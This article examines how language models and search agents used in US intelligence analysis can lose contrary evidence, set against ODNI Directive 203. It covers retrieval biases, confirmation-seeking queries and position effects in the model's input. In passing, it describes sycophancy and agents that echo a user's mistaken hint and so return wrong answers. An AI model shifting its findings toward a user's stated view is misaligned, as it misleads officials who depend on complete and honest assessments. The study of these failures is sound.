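# Selective neglect of contrary documents by language models in all-source intelligence analysis

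## The rule on using all sources, and what counts as neglect

All-source analysis is intelligence analysis that draws on every kind of reporting, such as intercepted communications, agents' reports, satellite imagery, and open sources like newspapers and company records. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which policymakers rely on a service both to gather information and to make sense of it. They receive a written judgment that they mostly cannot check for themselves, since they cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or walk around a foreign missile site.

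Under a written US rule, intelligence analysis should draw on all the relevant information available, and the report should acknowledge significant information that counts against its conclusion. US agencies have begun to use language models, AI systems that generate text, to sift reporting and help draft assessments. A model can break the rule without being told to and without writing a false sentence, if contrary documents are lost at any stage between the archive and the finished report. Contrary documents are those that count against the conclusion (research papers often call them "disconfirming"). Selective neglect is a loss of documents that affects one side of a question more than the other.

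### Directive 203

The rule came from reforms made after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The findings of the 9/11 Commission, published in July 2004, led to a new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and to changes in how intelligence agencies share information, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). Congress created the office in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations and "based on all sources of available intelligence".

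ODNI turned that duty into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it first issued on 21 June 2007. James Clapper, then the director, signed the version now in force, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on 2 January 2015. Its five standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available sources, and to follow nine more detailed "tradecraft" standards on matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and alternative hypotheses.

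Two amendments followed, both classed by ODNI as technical. One rearranged the role of the ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias and politicization, and the other required agency heads to ensure that analysts receive yearly training in the standards. Neither concerns the clauses on evidence. No newer version seems to have replaced the 2015 text. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 203, under a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". In July, the Federation of American Scientists' independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the 2015 date.

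Three clauses bear on contrary documents, and they sit in different parts of the directive.

| Clause | Wording | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| All sources (D.6.d) | Analysis "should be informed by all relevant information available" | The evidence that goes in |
| Contrary information (D.6.a) | Analysts "must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information" | The analyst's reasoning |
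| Acknowledgement (D.6.e(6)) | Products should "acknowledge significant supporting and contrary information affecting judgments" | The text that comes out |

Only the duty to consider contrary information is worded as a "must". Each agency has to run a program that reviews its analytic products against the standards, but a review of finished reports can do least to enforce the all-sources clause, which is the broadest of the three. A reviewer can see whether a report acknowledges any contrary information, but not whether the analysis took in everything relevant, because a report whose author never found a contrary cable reads the same as a report on a question where no such cable exists.

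### What the clauses leave undefined

The all-sources clause does not specify to whom the information must be available. A cable may be in one agency's archive, closed to an analyst at another. Under the next sentence of the directive, analysts' offices should identify critical gaps and work with collectors and data providers to gain access, so "available" must mean more than what an analyst already has. How much more is unclear.

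Which documents are available also depends on relations between the agencies. In November 2026 Reuters reported that intelligence sharing across the government had slowed and at times stopped (*US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*, The Jerusalem Post). Two officials told Reuters that the CIA no longer co-authored assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that combines the agencies' views. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. If the officials are right, the documents available for the same question could change from one year to the next, even if the rule stayed the same.

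There is no test for "relevant" either. Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a foreign government is reopening a closed missile plant, and one report in the file, from a utility company, records that the plant's electricity contract has lapsed. The report is marginal by topic because it never mentions missiles, but it may be the best evidence in the file for answering the question. The directive does not specify whether relevance depends on a document's topic or its bearing on the answer. It does let agencies apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose and production timeline, and analysis must also arrive in time to be useful. An analyst with two hours and an analyst with two months can presumably both comply after reading very different shares of the same file.

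A report can cite a document without using it. For example, a report on the plant could list the electricity contract among its sources even if the contract had no effect on its judgment. A document can also move an analyst's estimate from 80 percent to 60 percent without appearing in the text. The directive comes closest to addressing this problem with the source summary statement, a short account of the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence that explains which sources matter most to the key judgments. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes the broader complaint that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document".

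The word "significant" in the acknowledgement clause adds another difficulty, because a writer judges significance after reaching a conclusion, when contrary documents are likely to seem least significant.

### How a language model works through a file

A language model generates text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text that comes before. What it writes about a particular file therefore depends on the patterns it learned in training and the text in its input at that moment. That input must fit within the context window, a fixed limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

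An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so an 800-word report takes up a little under 1,100. A window of one million tokens would hold roughly 900 such reports, less the room needed for instructions and the answer. If the file on the missile plant has 5,000 reports of this length, more than four-fifths of them must be left out of the window at any one time.

Retrieval selects which documents enter the model's context window. In its simplest form, the user's question becomes a search query, software scores every document in the archive against it, and the highest-scoring documents, say the top 20, go into the window. The model has no access to the document that ranked twenty-first, and it gets no signal that the document exists unless the system's designers have built one in.

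Most serious work now runs through an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its output. On the plant question, an agent would run a search, open some of the results, write notes, use those notes to frame another search, and repeat until it had enough to draft an assessment. Repeated searches give the agent several more chances to find a document it missed. But early finds also shape later queries, so an agent that begins with reports of new construction at the plant may go on to search for cranes and cement rather than for unpaid electricity bills. Because a long task overruns the context window, many agents also use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary.

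### Four stages at which a document can drop out

For a contrary document to inform the assessment, the system has to complete four stages: finding it, reading it, weighing it and reporting it.

At the finding stage, the search may fail to bring the document into the context window. At the reading stage, the document is in the window but may still have little influence on the output. One known cause is the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which models make poorer use of information far from both the start and the end of a long input. At the weighing stage, the document affects the model's judgment less than it should, perhaps because it conflicts with the model's prior, the answer the model would give before seeing any documents. At the reporting stage, the judgment takes proper account of the document, but the final text leaves it out.

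The stages match the clauses of Directive 203 fairly well. A failure to find or read a document breaks the all-sources clause, a failure to weigh it breaks the duty to consider contrary information, and a failure to report it breaks the duty to acknowledge that information. The match is weaker for weighing, because people can agree on whether a search returned a document, but the directive doesn't say how to measure the weight it deserves. Giving a document little weight also isn't always neglect. The lapsed electricity contract might be a forgery, and the directive lists "denial and deception" among the things that affect a source's quality. An analyst who reads the contract, concludes that it is fake and explains why has followed the rule.

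Neglect is selective only if the system loses a larger share of the documents on one side of a question than on the other. Suppose the file holds 40 reports that point towards reopening and 10 that point against it. If 20 of the 40 and 5 of the 10 survive all four stages, the system has lost half of each. That is heavy neglect and breaches the all-sources clause, but it is not selective. If 20 and 1 survive, the survival rates are 50 percent and 10 percent, and the loss is selective. The two sides must be fixed in advance, because if the model's conclusion determines which reports count as "contrary", the label changes with the answer. A model that had read the other nine reports might have concluded that the plant was staying shut, and the 40 reports of reopening would then have been the contrary ones. Counting also treats all documents as equal, which they are not.

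Three other faults can leave a report just as lopsided, and the remedies differ. One is invention, where a model may cite a source that does not exist or attribute to a real source something it does not contain. A reader who looks up the citations will catch this. That check does not reveal selective neglect, since every sentence in the report may be true and correctly sourced.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards an opinion the user has voiced. An evaluator can distinguish it from neglect by changing the user's stated opinion while keeping the file the same. If the report omits the electricity contract whatever opinion the user states, sycophancy does not explain the omission.

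If a model slants its work because someone told it to favour a particular answer, removing the instruction should remove the slant. Human analysts sometimes slant their work deliberately without an explicit order. The officials who spoke to Reuters described analysts who avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. Those analysts know what they are leaving out. When a model omits a document because it never retrieved it, the omission isn't deliberate, and the model's operators may have no idea that anything is missing. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a similar point about digital tools in general in *Judgment Under Tempo*. He argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility put pressures on judgment that are "structural rather than intentional" and seldom show up as immediate error.

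Some cases fall between these categories. An officer who asks the agent for evidence that the plant is reopening has not ordered a slanted assessment, and may just have worded the request carelessly. But the agent uses that wording in its search query, so the results may favor documents that suggest a reopening. It makes sense to count this as neglect, because the officer wanted a full answer and did not get one.

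Which part of the rule applies depends on whether the slant was intended. The 2007 version of Directive 203, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, warned against assessments distorted "with the intent of supporting or advocating" a policy or viewpoint. The 2015 text drops the word "intent" from its clause on political independence, but that clause still concerns advocacy, so it does not cover search software that merely ranks a cable twenty-first. The all-sources clause does, because it concerns whether relevant information informed the analysis and does not mention motive.

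### What the agencies are doing, and Directive 505

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public account of the agency's plans for AI, as reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and triage material for human analysts. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described that report as written with no human involvement. Defense One's article does not make that claim, and it quotes Ellis as promising that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

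The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intercepts, has similar aims. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to sift data "much faster" than the days or weeks it now takes, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Another NSA official, Kosiba, told GovCIO that the goal is to enhance analysts, not replace them (*Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026).

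Triage and drafting correspond to the first and last of the four stages, finding and reporting. Keeping a human in charge of the thinking in between guards against bad weighing, but it does little to recover a document that triage has already set aside. The plan to compare drafts with tradecraft standards has the same weakness as human review of finished products. Software can flag a draft that mentions no contrary information, but it cannot determine whether the archive held any unless it searches the archive again.

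The agencies' general policy on AI is Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias, but its only sentence on analytic bias refers the reader to Directive 203 and its implementing guidance. So the standard for a model's handling of evidence is, for now, Directive 203, which ODNI wrote in 2015 for human analysts, with an instruction to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning". It is not clear what would count as a model's compliance with that instruction.

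More usefully, Directive 505 also requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can comply with Directive 203 and the separate directive on sourcing. To that end, agencies must give AI systems access to data in line with the "responsibility to provide", an existing principle on sharing information between agencies, subject to existing exemptions. This at least partly answers the question of availability, because an agency that denied its AI system access to material it ought to share would be in breach. Agencies must also keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs, as far as practicable, and must audit their systems periodically. A record of inputs would show which documents entered the context window, but not which ones the search did not return.

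Under Directive 505, intelligence staff remain accountable for any analysis they derive from AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace what it produces. An officer can challenge a judgment that looks wrong. But if the draft on the missile plant is fluent, accurate and well sourced, and the electricity contract ranked twenty-first in the search, the officer has no particular reason to challenge the draft.

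## How search leaves contrary documents out

The search that fills a language model's context window typically relies on a dense retriever, a model that ranks documents by how closely their numerical representations match the query's. A contrary document may resemble the query less than the documents it contradicts do, and so rank below them.

### From a question to a ranked list

Before anyone asks a question, an embedding model (a neural network that turns text into numbers) converts each document in the archive into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Its training pulls a query's vector towards the vectors of texts that answer it, so texts on the same subject end up pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the model turns it into a vector as well. Software then scores each document *d* against the query *q*, often by the cosine of the angle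 between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator divides by their lengths, so that only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the vectors have the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The *k* documents with the highest scores go to the language model.

In this simplified example, the question is whether the closed missile plant is reopening, and each vector has only three entries, one each for missiles, activity at the site, and bills and accounts. The entries of real vectors have no such labels. The query vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and *k* is 4.

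| Report | Vector | Score | Passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source expects missile plant to reopen in spring | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.985 | Yes |
| Official denies that missile plant will reopen | (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.975 | Yes |
| Imagery shows cranes and new roofing at the site | (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.928 | Yes |
| Missile engineers are moving to the region | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.848 | Yes |
| Site's electricity contract has lapsed | (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.829 | No |
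| House prices in the nearest town | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.314 | No |

For the electricity contract, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76. Dividing by the vector's length, 0.917, gives 0.829, so the contract report falls 0.019 below the cutoff. The official's denial also counts against reopening, but it passes easily because it shares the question's vocabulary. The formula doesn't measure how far a document should move an analyst's estimate. It ranks the denial second and the contract fifth, even though an official can easily issue a false denial and a missile plant can hardly run without electricity.

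Search can also leave out contrary documents because they are outnumbered. If a file has 40 reports for reopening and 10 against, the reports for reopening can take all 20 places in the search results if most of them echo the question's wording. A larger *k* helps, but the context window limits how large it can be.

### Topic and stance

The example assumes that a retriever responds to topic and largely ignores which side a document takes. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 63,372 pairs of documents. For each pair, a language model edited a document that supported a claim so that it supported the claim's negation, leaving the rest unchanged. In one case, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became one saying that it often remains elevated. Two dense retrievers scored the original above the edited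 version in 56 and 52 percent of the pairs they could compare, which is close to chance. BM25, a standard keyword search formula that gives more weight to rare shared words, scored the original higher in 69 percent of its pairs, and in 84 percent of those where the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text.

Abrishamchian and colleagues treat BM25's more reliable separation of a claim from its negation as an advantage. But an analyst who needs both sides is better served by a retriever that chooses between them almost at random, because the contrary version then has almost the same chance of reaching the model. The study also found that adding the negated claims and edited documents to the collection reduced the share of relevant points covered by the top 20 results, by about 0.15 for BM25 and 0.18 for the dense retrievers. Part of that fall occurred because the test nearly doubled the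 number of relevant points while the list stayed at 20 results.

Search that ignores a document's stance becomes a problem when someone asks for the opposing view. *Reproducing NevIR* (Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents that differ in a single negation, with two queries, each matching one document. A retriever passes only if it ranks the matching document higher for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. Most of the older neural systems did no better than guessing. Language models that reorder a whole list of results did best, but still worse than people.

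Telling the search model which side to look for does not solve the problem either. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. With the strongest model, 39.7 percent of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Passing the results through a second ranking model, which needs more compute, only cut the figure to 38.5 percent. Further training on examples of opposed arguments cut it to 2 percent on similar data, but on another test set the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. The model had learned to rely more on words like "refutes" and less on the subject. So an officer who types "evidence against the plant reopening" into an ordinary dense retriever will get documents about reopening, many of them in favour.

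Real contrary documents are seldom edited copies of supporting ones. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), which describes a search system for biomedical questions, assumes that contradicting evidence is rare and worded differently from supporting evidence. When looking for contradictions, the system therefore fetches 1,000 candidates by keyword, compared with 100 when looking for support, and filters them with 23 patterns of clinical negation. Similar patterns would catch the official's denial but would probably miss the electricity contract, which undercuts the case for reopening without negating any statement about it.

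Most retrieval datasets emphasise supporting evidence, as *MRMR* (2025) points out, so standard tests are not much help in measuring losses of this kind. The claim that contrary intelligence reports rank lower because of their wording is therefore an inference from how the score works. The inference is fairly safe for indirect evidence like the contract, but it doesn't apply to a flat denial.

### Short, early, literal and repetitive texts

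A document's score also depends on features unrelated to its value as evidence. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested dense retrievers on pairs of documents that both contained the answer to a factual question but were built to differ in one respect, with 250 queries per test. The retrievers gave higher scores to the document that was shorter, had the answer at the start, spelled a name exactly as the query did, or mentioned the name more often.

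A paired t-statistic measures each effect. It is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, which estimates how much that average would vary by chance. Values beyond about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. When the query used the short form of a name, an exact match in the document produced values of 14.4 and 16.6 for two widely used retrievers. Repetition had a weaker effect than the other three factors.

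The biases also have a stronger effect in combination. In a harsher test, one document opened by repeating the name in the query and never gave the answer, while the other gave the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8 percent of pairs. Most of these retrievers are small by current standards, but even the largest, ReasonIR-8B, scored only 8 percent. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the pairs to be hard, so these are worst-case figures.

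None of these biases depends on stance. They produce selective neglect only if contrary reports are more often long, indirect or use different names. That could easily happen with the missile plant. The contract might appear on page 30 of a utility's filing, under a street address, while the agents' reports on reopening are three paragraphs long and name the plant in the first line. In another file the contrary reports might be the short ones, and the same biases would make them easier to find. All these tests used encyclopedia text and factual questions, so an agency would have to measure on its own documents which reports the biases favor.

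Training can change at least one of these biases. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models of varied design as retrievers, four times each, on about 41,000 examples per run. The relevant passage was at the beginning of the documents in one run, in the middle in another, at the end in a third, and in all three positions equally often in the fourth. Each retriever did best on documents whose evidence was where its training had placed it. For Qwen3-0.6B, ranking quality for early evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 after training on beginnings and 0.42 after training on endings. For late evidence, the figures were 0.41 and 0.70.

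Balanced training cut the sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 percent compared with the worst of the skewed runs, with little or no loss in average quality on tests that varied the position. But the retrievers trained on beginnings scored higher across three standard benchmarks, averaging 0.39 against 0.35 for the balanced ones, because two of the benchmarks have most of their evidence near the start of documents. An agency that picked its retriever by benchmark score could end up with the one most likely to miss evidence late in a document.

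### Passages that contain the expected answer

A dense retriever starts life as a language model, and it keeps much of what that model learned about the world. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this knowledge affects which passages rank highest. One of their queries asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. They compared the score of a passage stating that Roy has citizenship in India with that of an identical passage naming Bulgaria. To measure how strongly the model expected India, they had it complete the phrase "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and calculated

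$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

They ran 1,000 such comparisons for each of eight retrievers, using only cases where *x* was positive. If the expected answer made no difference, its passage would score higher half the time. It scored higher in 62.5 percent of cases for the least affected retriever and 94.6 percent for the most affected, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which was also the largest of the eight. The gap in scores tended to grow with *x*, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

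In a second test, the expected answer appeared in a passage that did not address the question, such as one stating that Roy died in India. These passages outranked passages like the one about Bulgarian citizenship in 37 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the retriever.

Avigad and colleagues also tested the retrievers on questions with several correct answers, searching a natural collection of text, because a retriever could be right to favour India when the Bulgarian passage is false. All the retrievers still tended to rank evidence for the answer the model had learned above evidence for the other correct answers.

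This bias matters more for contrary documents than a bias towards short texts does, because a contrary document is often the one with the unexpected answer. If an archive holds ten old reports naming one general as commander of a missile brigade and a new one naming a successor, the new report is at a disadvantage precisely because it is news. (The same prior can act a second time, when the model weighs the documents it has received.)

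Applying the experiment's results to the archive is still an inference. The main tests used one-token answers and one-sentence passages built from templates, and Avigad and colleagues caution that their percentages do not describe factual queries in general. A question such as "Is the plant reopening?" has no name to fill in, and the study did not test whether a retriever favours an expected "yes" or "no". The finding applies most naturally to questions that ask who, where or which supplier.

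### What rewriting the query repairs

Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on six retrievers, using the paired documents of Fayyaz and colleagues. Simple rephrasing looked best, lowering the average t-statistic from 8.7 to 4.0 and the number of significant biases from 21 to 13 out of 24 combinations of retriever and bias.

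Much of this improvement was only apparent. A t-statistic divides the average difference in score by its standard error, so it falls either when the difference shrinks or when the scores become noisier. If the average difference is 0.05 and the standard error 0.005, the statistic is 10. If rewriting raises the standard error to 0.0125, the statistic drops to 4, but the retriever still scores the same documents higher by the same average margin. Goyal and colleagues checked for this by correlating scores with each feature. After simple rephrasing, scores correlated slightly less with document length but far more with the position of the answer and the repetition of query terms.

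Two of the other methods have a model write an imaginary passage that would answer the question. HyDE searches with that passage instead of the query, and Query2Doc adds it to the query. Both weakened the link between scores and document length or literal overlap, but did little to weaken the link between scores and repetition, perhaps because the imaginary passages repeat the query's terms.

On a difficult test that combines several biases, simple rephrasing left three retrievers with scores between 0 and 4 percent. HyDE raised one of them from 2 to 20 percent, but the other two reached only 3 and 4 percent. A variant reached 26 percent after the rewriting model received extra training on the source document behind each pair. Someone still searching for that document could not do this training.

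HyDE may miss contrary evidence, a risk that Goyal and colleagues did not test. The imaginary passage it uses as a query must describe one outcome. If the model writes about cranes and new roofing at the missile plant, the search will look for similar documents. Writing two passages, one in which the plant reopens and one in which it stays shut, would be a natural precaution.

### Which queries an agent chooses

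Even a good retriever can still miss contrary documents if an agent searches only for one side. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since 1960, when Peter Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes" and learns little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would show that the suspected rule was wrong.

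*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a version of this rule-finding task, counting three models twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each model had 45 rounds, and in each round it stated a guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. All eleven mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. For every 100 of these, they proposed between 14 and 72 that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6 to 73 percent, and models that proposed contradicting triples more often tended to find the rule more often.

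Two instructions borrowed from research on people changed this behaviour. The first was to pick a property of the model's last triple and construct an opposite. The second was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. For the six models in reasoning mode, the success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent, averaged over both instructions. For the five without it, the first instruction raised the average from 19 to 25 percent and the second lowered it to 13 percent. Training can also instil the habit. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained a small model on the responses of a larger one that had followed the first instruction, the small model's success rate almost tripled without any instruction in its prompt.

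Testing a case that fits one's guess is not always a mistake, because it can refute a guess that is broader than the truth, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If the guess is "even numbers" and the rule is "even numbers in increasing order", then 8, 2, 4 fits the guess but gets the answer "no". Document search offers less of this protection, because a top-*k* system returns *k* documents whatever the query. An agent that searches for construction at the missile plant will get the nearest matches even if there has been no construction, and it has to recognise from their content that the answer was "no". This makes the habit look more dangerous in document search than in a number game, though the experiment involved no documents.

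Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a search tool and tested them on fictional archives. Each archive had 19 to 29 very short generated documents, some supporting the right answer to a question and some a wrong one. The agent could run keyword searches that returned up to three results each, and open the documents it chose. In one condition the user only asked the question, for instance who wrote a certain set of tables. In another the user added that they thought it was a particular person (the wrong one) but were not sure, and asked the agent to check.

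The hint affected some models much more than others. The share of runs in which the search returned any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 41 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points in both. The drop in retrieval was 9.5 points for Qwen3-Next and close to zero for the other six models in the comparison. Three of those six still gave more wrong answers, so their errors arose after the search.

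Luna's queries tended to repeat the name the user had suggested, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that contain it. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether Luna was searching for confirmation or just copying the user's words. Either way, an officer who asks for evidence that the plant is reopening could miss contrary reports. The size of the loss in a real archive is unknown, since a dense retriever might depend less on a single name, and an agent with more than eight tool calls might find the reports it first missed.

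*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that health questions worded around a false assumption led to fewer correct answers than neutrally worded ones, but it did not measure which documents the search returned.

An agent's own earlier work can also narrow its search. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten search steps along a dead end and gave others an equally long but neutral record. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead-end record. For seven of them, the difference was between 4 and 17 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 percent of runs after the neutral record and 23.5 percent after the dead-end record.

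Xiao and Yu also told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. This restored much of what Luna and Sol had lost and raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points. One model, MiniMax M2.5, opened more contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate, so the instruction needs testing on each model before use.

If an agent told to look for contrary evidence searches for "evidence against the plant reopening", the retriever will match "plant reopening" and mostly ignore "against". It is probably better to search separately for each sign that would be expected if the plant were staying shut, such as a lapsed power contract, idle rail sidings or staff taking jobs elsewhere, in the words a utility or a railway would use. These searches will still miss contrary documents that neither the officer nor the agent thought to look for, and estimating how many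 there are requires reading a random sample of the documents the search did not return.

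## How a document's place in the input affects its use

The software puts the documents returned by a search into the context window, often in ranked order and with the question at the end. The electricity contract might come first, last or somewhere among several hundred reports. Its position can change how much it influences the model's answer, even though position has no bearing on its value as evidence.

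### The experiment that named the effect

Nelson Liu and colleagues described the lost-in-the-middle effect in July 2023. They gave language models questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, though a retriever had ranked the others highly for the same question. Liu's team moved the passage with the answer to different positions, kept the others in the same order, and counted the models' correct answers.

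The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. They generally did best when the answer was near the start or end of the input. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76 percent of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 54 percent when it came tenth and 63 percent when it came last. With no passages, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training and got 56 percent right, slightly more than when the passage came tenth.

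Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that later studies found the same pattern in legal analysis and code completion. The models from 2023 are long obsolete, but the curve is still worth explaining because part of it seems to come from a design that current models share.

### Attention, the causal mask and residual connections

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer processes each token separately. The attention step moves information from one token to another.

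For each token, the layer computes three new vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well *i*'s query matches *j*'s key:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and token *i* receives the weighted average of the value vectors. In a trained model, a word in the question can therefore draw heavily on one matching word hundreds of pages earlier.

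The sum in the denominator stops at *i* because of the causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could read that token from the input. The mask also means that if the question comes after the documents, the model processes every document without information about the question.

A residual connection adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Some of the token's original content can therefore pass through all the layers without being mixed with other content.

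The model computes its next word from the final token's vector in the top layer, so a document can affect the answer only to the extent that its content reaches that vector.

### Why influence gathers at the start

Chowdhury calculated how much each input token contributes to the final token in an untrained network. The network's queries and keys are random, so their products are close to zero and the attention weights are roughly equal. Token *i* therefore averages itself and all the tokens before it, giving each a weight of about 1/*i*.

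The table uses four tokens to show what happens when layers repeat this averaging. It gives each token's share of the final token's vector and leaves out residual connections.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

After one layer, all four tokens have equal shares in the fourth token's vector. But the first token also makes up half of the second token's vector and a third of the third token's. When the second layer averages the four vectors, the first token's share is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52. The fourth token's share is 1/16, because it appears in only one of the four vectors and makes up a quarter of it.

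For a long input, let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the whole, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Define influence so that 1 is what a token would have if all tokens counted equally. With one layer, influence is 1 everywhere. With two, information from *x* can reach the end through any intermediate point *z* after *x*, and the vector at *z* is an average over a stretch of length *z*, which gives *x* a weight of 1/*z*. Adding up these routes gives

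$$\rho_2(x)=\int_x^1\frac{dz}{z}=\ln\frac{1}{x}$$

A third layer repeats the step with the two-layer result inside the integral:

$$\rho_3(x)=\int_x^1\frac{1}{z}\ln\frac{z}{x}\,dz=\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^2$$

Every further layer integrates once more, so for *H* layers

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With three layers, influence is about 10.6 at *x* = 0.01, 0.24 at the midpoint and 0.006 at *x* = 0.9. Integrating the curve gives the first tenth of the input about 60 percent of the total influence and the second half about 3 percent.

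This curve only goes down, so it accounts for the left arm of the U and not the right. Residual connections supply the other arm in Chowdhury's calculation. Suppose each layer keeps a fraction *s* of a token's own vector and takes the rest from the average. If ρ<sub>*r*</sub> is the earlier curve for *r* layers, influence at *x* is now

$$\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\,s^{H-r}(1-s)^r\,\rho_r(x)\;+\;s^H\,\delta(1-x)$$

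The last term, where δ stands for a quantity concentrated at a single point, is a spike at the final token. It is there because that token's content can skip the averaging in every layer. The sum covers routes that pass through the averaging in *r* layers and skip it in the others. With three layers and *s* = 0.5, the spike has one-eighth of all the influence, or about 256 times an equal share in an input of 2,048 tokens. Elsewhere the curve is flatter than before, with values of 3.4 near the start (*x* = 0.01), 0.67 at the midpoint and 0.42 at *x* = 0.9.

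But the spike is only one token wide, and the last token of a prompt is normally the end of the question or a formatting mark. So the spike alone can't explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo used the last passage better than the tenth. Training seems to widen it. In a trained model, Chowdhury found the spike spread back over the final 10 to 15 percent of the input, which would include the last few documents of a long file.

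### What three theories leave open

To check the formula, Chowdhury took Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, before any training and measured how strongly a small change to each input token changed the final token's vector. This measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted influence. Chowdhury then compared the untrained model with its trained version on 200 inputs. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after, so ordinary training had not flattened the curve. Training also added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

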